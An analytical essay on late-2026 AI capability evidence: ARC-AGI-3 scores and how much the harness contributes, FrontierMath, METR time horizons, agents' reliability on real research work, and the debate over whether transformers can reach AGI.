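When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. The table combines official results on games that ARC Prize keeps private with a test that OpenAI ran on the easier public games:

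| Model | What it keeps between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its visible replies | Private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its visible notes | Private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Its visible notes | Private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its visible notes | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes and private reasoning | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its visible notes | Public | 13.3% |
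| GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes and private reasoning | Public | 38.3% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used to produce Astra's scores. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its reply. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the conversation instead of cutting off the beginning when it gets too long.

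### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The scores don't support the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness added 55 points, while changing the harness around Astra added 37. Sol had much the same memory features and still got only 38.3% on easier games, so better memory did not make up for a weaker model.

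The extra memory is also quite modest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that without it, the harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short comments. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. With both problems fixed, Sol tripled its score and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the model, so it has a reason to prefer a flattering test. But the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes, whereas people remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

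This explanation fits an odd result on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". A model without private reasoning can still work things out in its visible reply, which remains available on the next move. This may also be why Astra reached 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none". Because that setting doesn't necessarily stop the model from reasoning in writing, the score may not support The Next Web's conclusion that the harness mattered more than reasoning.

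Harnesses that let a model write and run programs can raise scores far more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with such a harness, after writing 734 scripts for 25 games. According to The Next Web, Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. But Strands Agents is promoting its own software, and its 25 games are probably the public ones, since there are exactly 25 of those. ARC Prize never counts results on public games, because a developer can study them and build in the right strategy. In ARC Prize's own trials, a harness that researchers had built around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one further game but left it at 0% on another.

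The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, so Astra's result is harder to attribute to them. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than people do. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, tracked the positions of objects, and planned several moves ahead. But it used computing far less efficiently than people do. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with $13 to $18 for a human tester.

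ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's results may also reflect practice on similar games. While solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering, which its prompt hadn't mentioned, so its training had probably included many such puzzles. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to guard against this, but it can't see what OpenAI trained Astra on.

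Even with that doubt, the result weakens the claim that a system built around a language model can't learn a new environment from scratch. The system learned these games using text in its context, and the published accounts contain no indication that its weights changed while it played.

### Harder mathematics and longer tasks

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 supports the same conclusion about exact reasoning. QbitAI put the best score at about 5% when the problem set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now claims 98%.

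These measurements are less precise than they look. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch post gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Errors of that size can change which company is ahead, but they can't account for a rise from 5% to 98%.

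METR has had to rebuild its time-horizon test, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, because the old tasks had become too easy for the models. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is 800 times the three minutes that GPT-5.5 managed without written steps, though the tasks are very different.

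Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Success and reliability at real work

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The last two fit METR's curve to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

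| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the length of task that agents complete half the time doubled about every five months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew. The estimate is uncertain because its curve rests on only two rounded figures per month, and the task lengths for 80% success lie well outside the range those figures cover. Researchers may also give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds slow growth at 80% success. He estimates that task length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google.

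Naam compares these numbers with projections based on METR's benchmark, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were generally skilled but new to the code. An expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, presumably because real work has vaguer goals and no automatic check at the end.

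The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard it sets for employees.

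Repeated attempts show the same unreliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of reading figures from spreadsheets and reports (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. A newer model can also be worse at some tasks. The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra weaker than its predecessor at reasoning over long contexts.

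The most direct test of open-ended work is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and Opus 4.8 is older than Astra, but METR also found sound engineering and poor research in November.

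The transformer's design is one possible explanation for this, but the evidence allows others. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research direction is promising, so a network of any design might have the same weakness after the same training. Fixed weights are a more plausible cause of poor results inside a company, where an employee has absorbed months of context that an agent has to read afresh. None of these studies compares two architectures, so they can't show which explanation is right.

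### What the developers keep secret

The strongest systems would be better evidence about transformers if their designs were public. OpenAI's chief scientist has given an upper limit for the depth of Astra's computation, but the network could still differ from a plain transformer in other ways.

Outsiders also cannot see where the model ends and the harness begins. ARC Prize reaches each model through a service that *ARC-AGI-3* calls a "blackbox", because the model may use hidden tools behind it. The paper also predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move behind that service. Chain of thought, for example, started as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

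METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help its competitors.

### The case for something new

Critics of scaling often cite a survey in a report by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to van der Weij's web forum summary of the survey, about two thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were from North America.

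The result is weaker evidence against transformers than it may seem. The question was about current approaches in general, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a transformer to be part of the solution. The report also came out in March 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3, and the respondents' views may have changed since then in either direction.

Individual sceptics have different reasons:

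- **Yann LeCun** still holds that a system needs the kind of world model he proposed in 2022. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.
- **François Chollet** defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3*, of which he is the benchmark designer, argues that reasoning models work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and training can check their answers exactly. In an older remark quoted by Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models drew money away from other ideas.
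- **Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field needs new research more than further scaling.
- **Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks fail outside their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

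Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against all four views, though less than it first appears to. Astra built a kind of world model, but only of small, deterministic games, whereas LeCun means models of the physical world. Chollet's efficiency measure no longer separates people from machines on these games, but the weak results on open-ended research fit his point about checkable answers. Marcus could argue that much of the success came from symbols, especially when Opus 5 and Astra wrote search programs for each game. His opponents could answer that an ordinary network wrote those symbols without anyone building them in.

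Some former insiders have also changed their minds. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Jerry Tworek was one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning while he was at OpenAI. He now says that it has not led to AGI, and is working on a new architecture. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, the head of Pathway, argues for models that reason in latent space and learn from experience. She and LeCun both have a commercial interest in their forecasts because their companies are developing the models they advocate.

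### The case for carrying on

People who expect current methods to go further rely mainly on the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), about 80% of the acceleration could be due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

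Some recent gains are in areas where critics expected language models to struggle. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can control robots on tasks for which it had no specific training. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic also says that the model did better than most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. These are the company's claims about its own product, and controlling a simulated pair of arms is very different from working in a house or on a building site. But if the claims are true, they are evidence against LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text will make no progress in dealing with the physical world.

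Rapid progress doesn't show that the architecture has stayed the same, since developers could be changing it without saying so, or that a different one wouldn't do better. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be able to discover new science. He sells those models, so he has an incentive to promote them. He has also said that he expects a further architecture to bring a gain as large as the transformer's. The two predictions are compatible if current systems help researchers find that architecture. But the search would depend on judging which research directions are promising, and METR and Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents were weakest at this.
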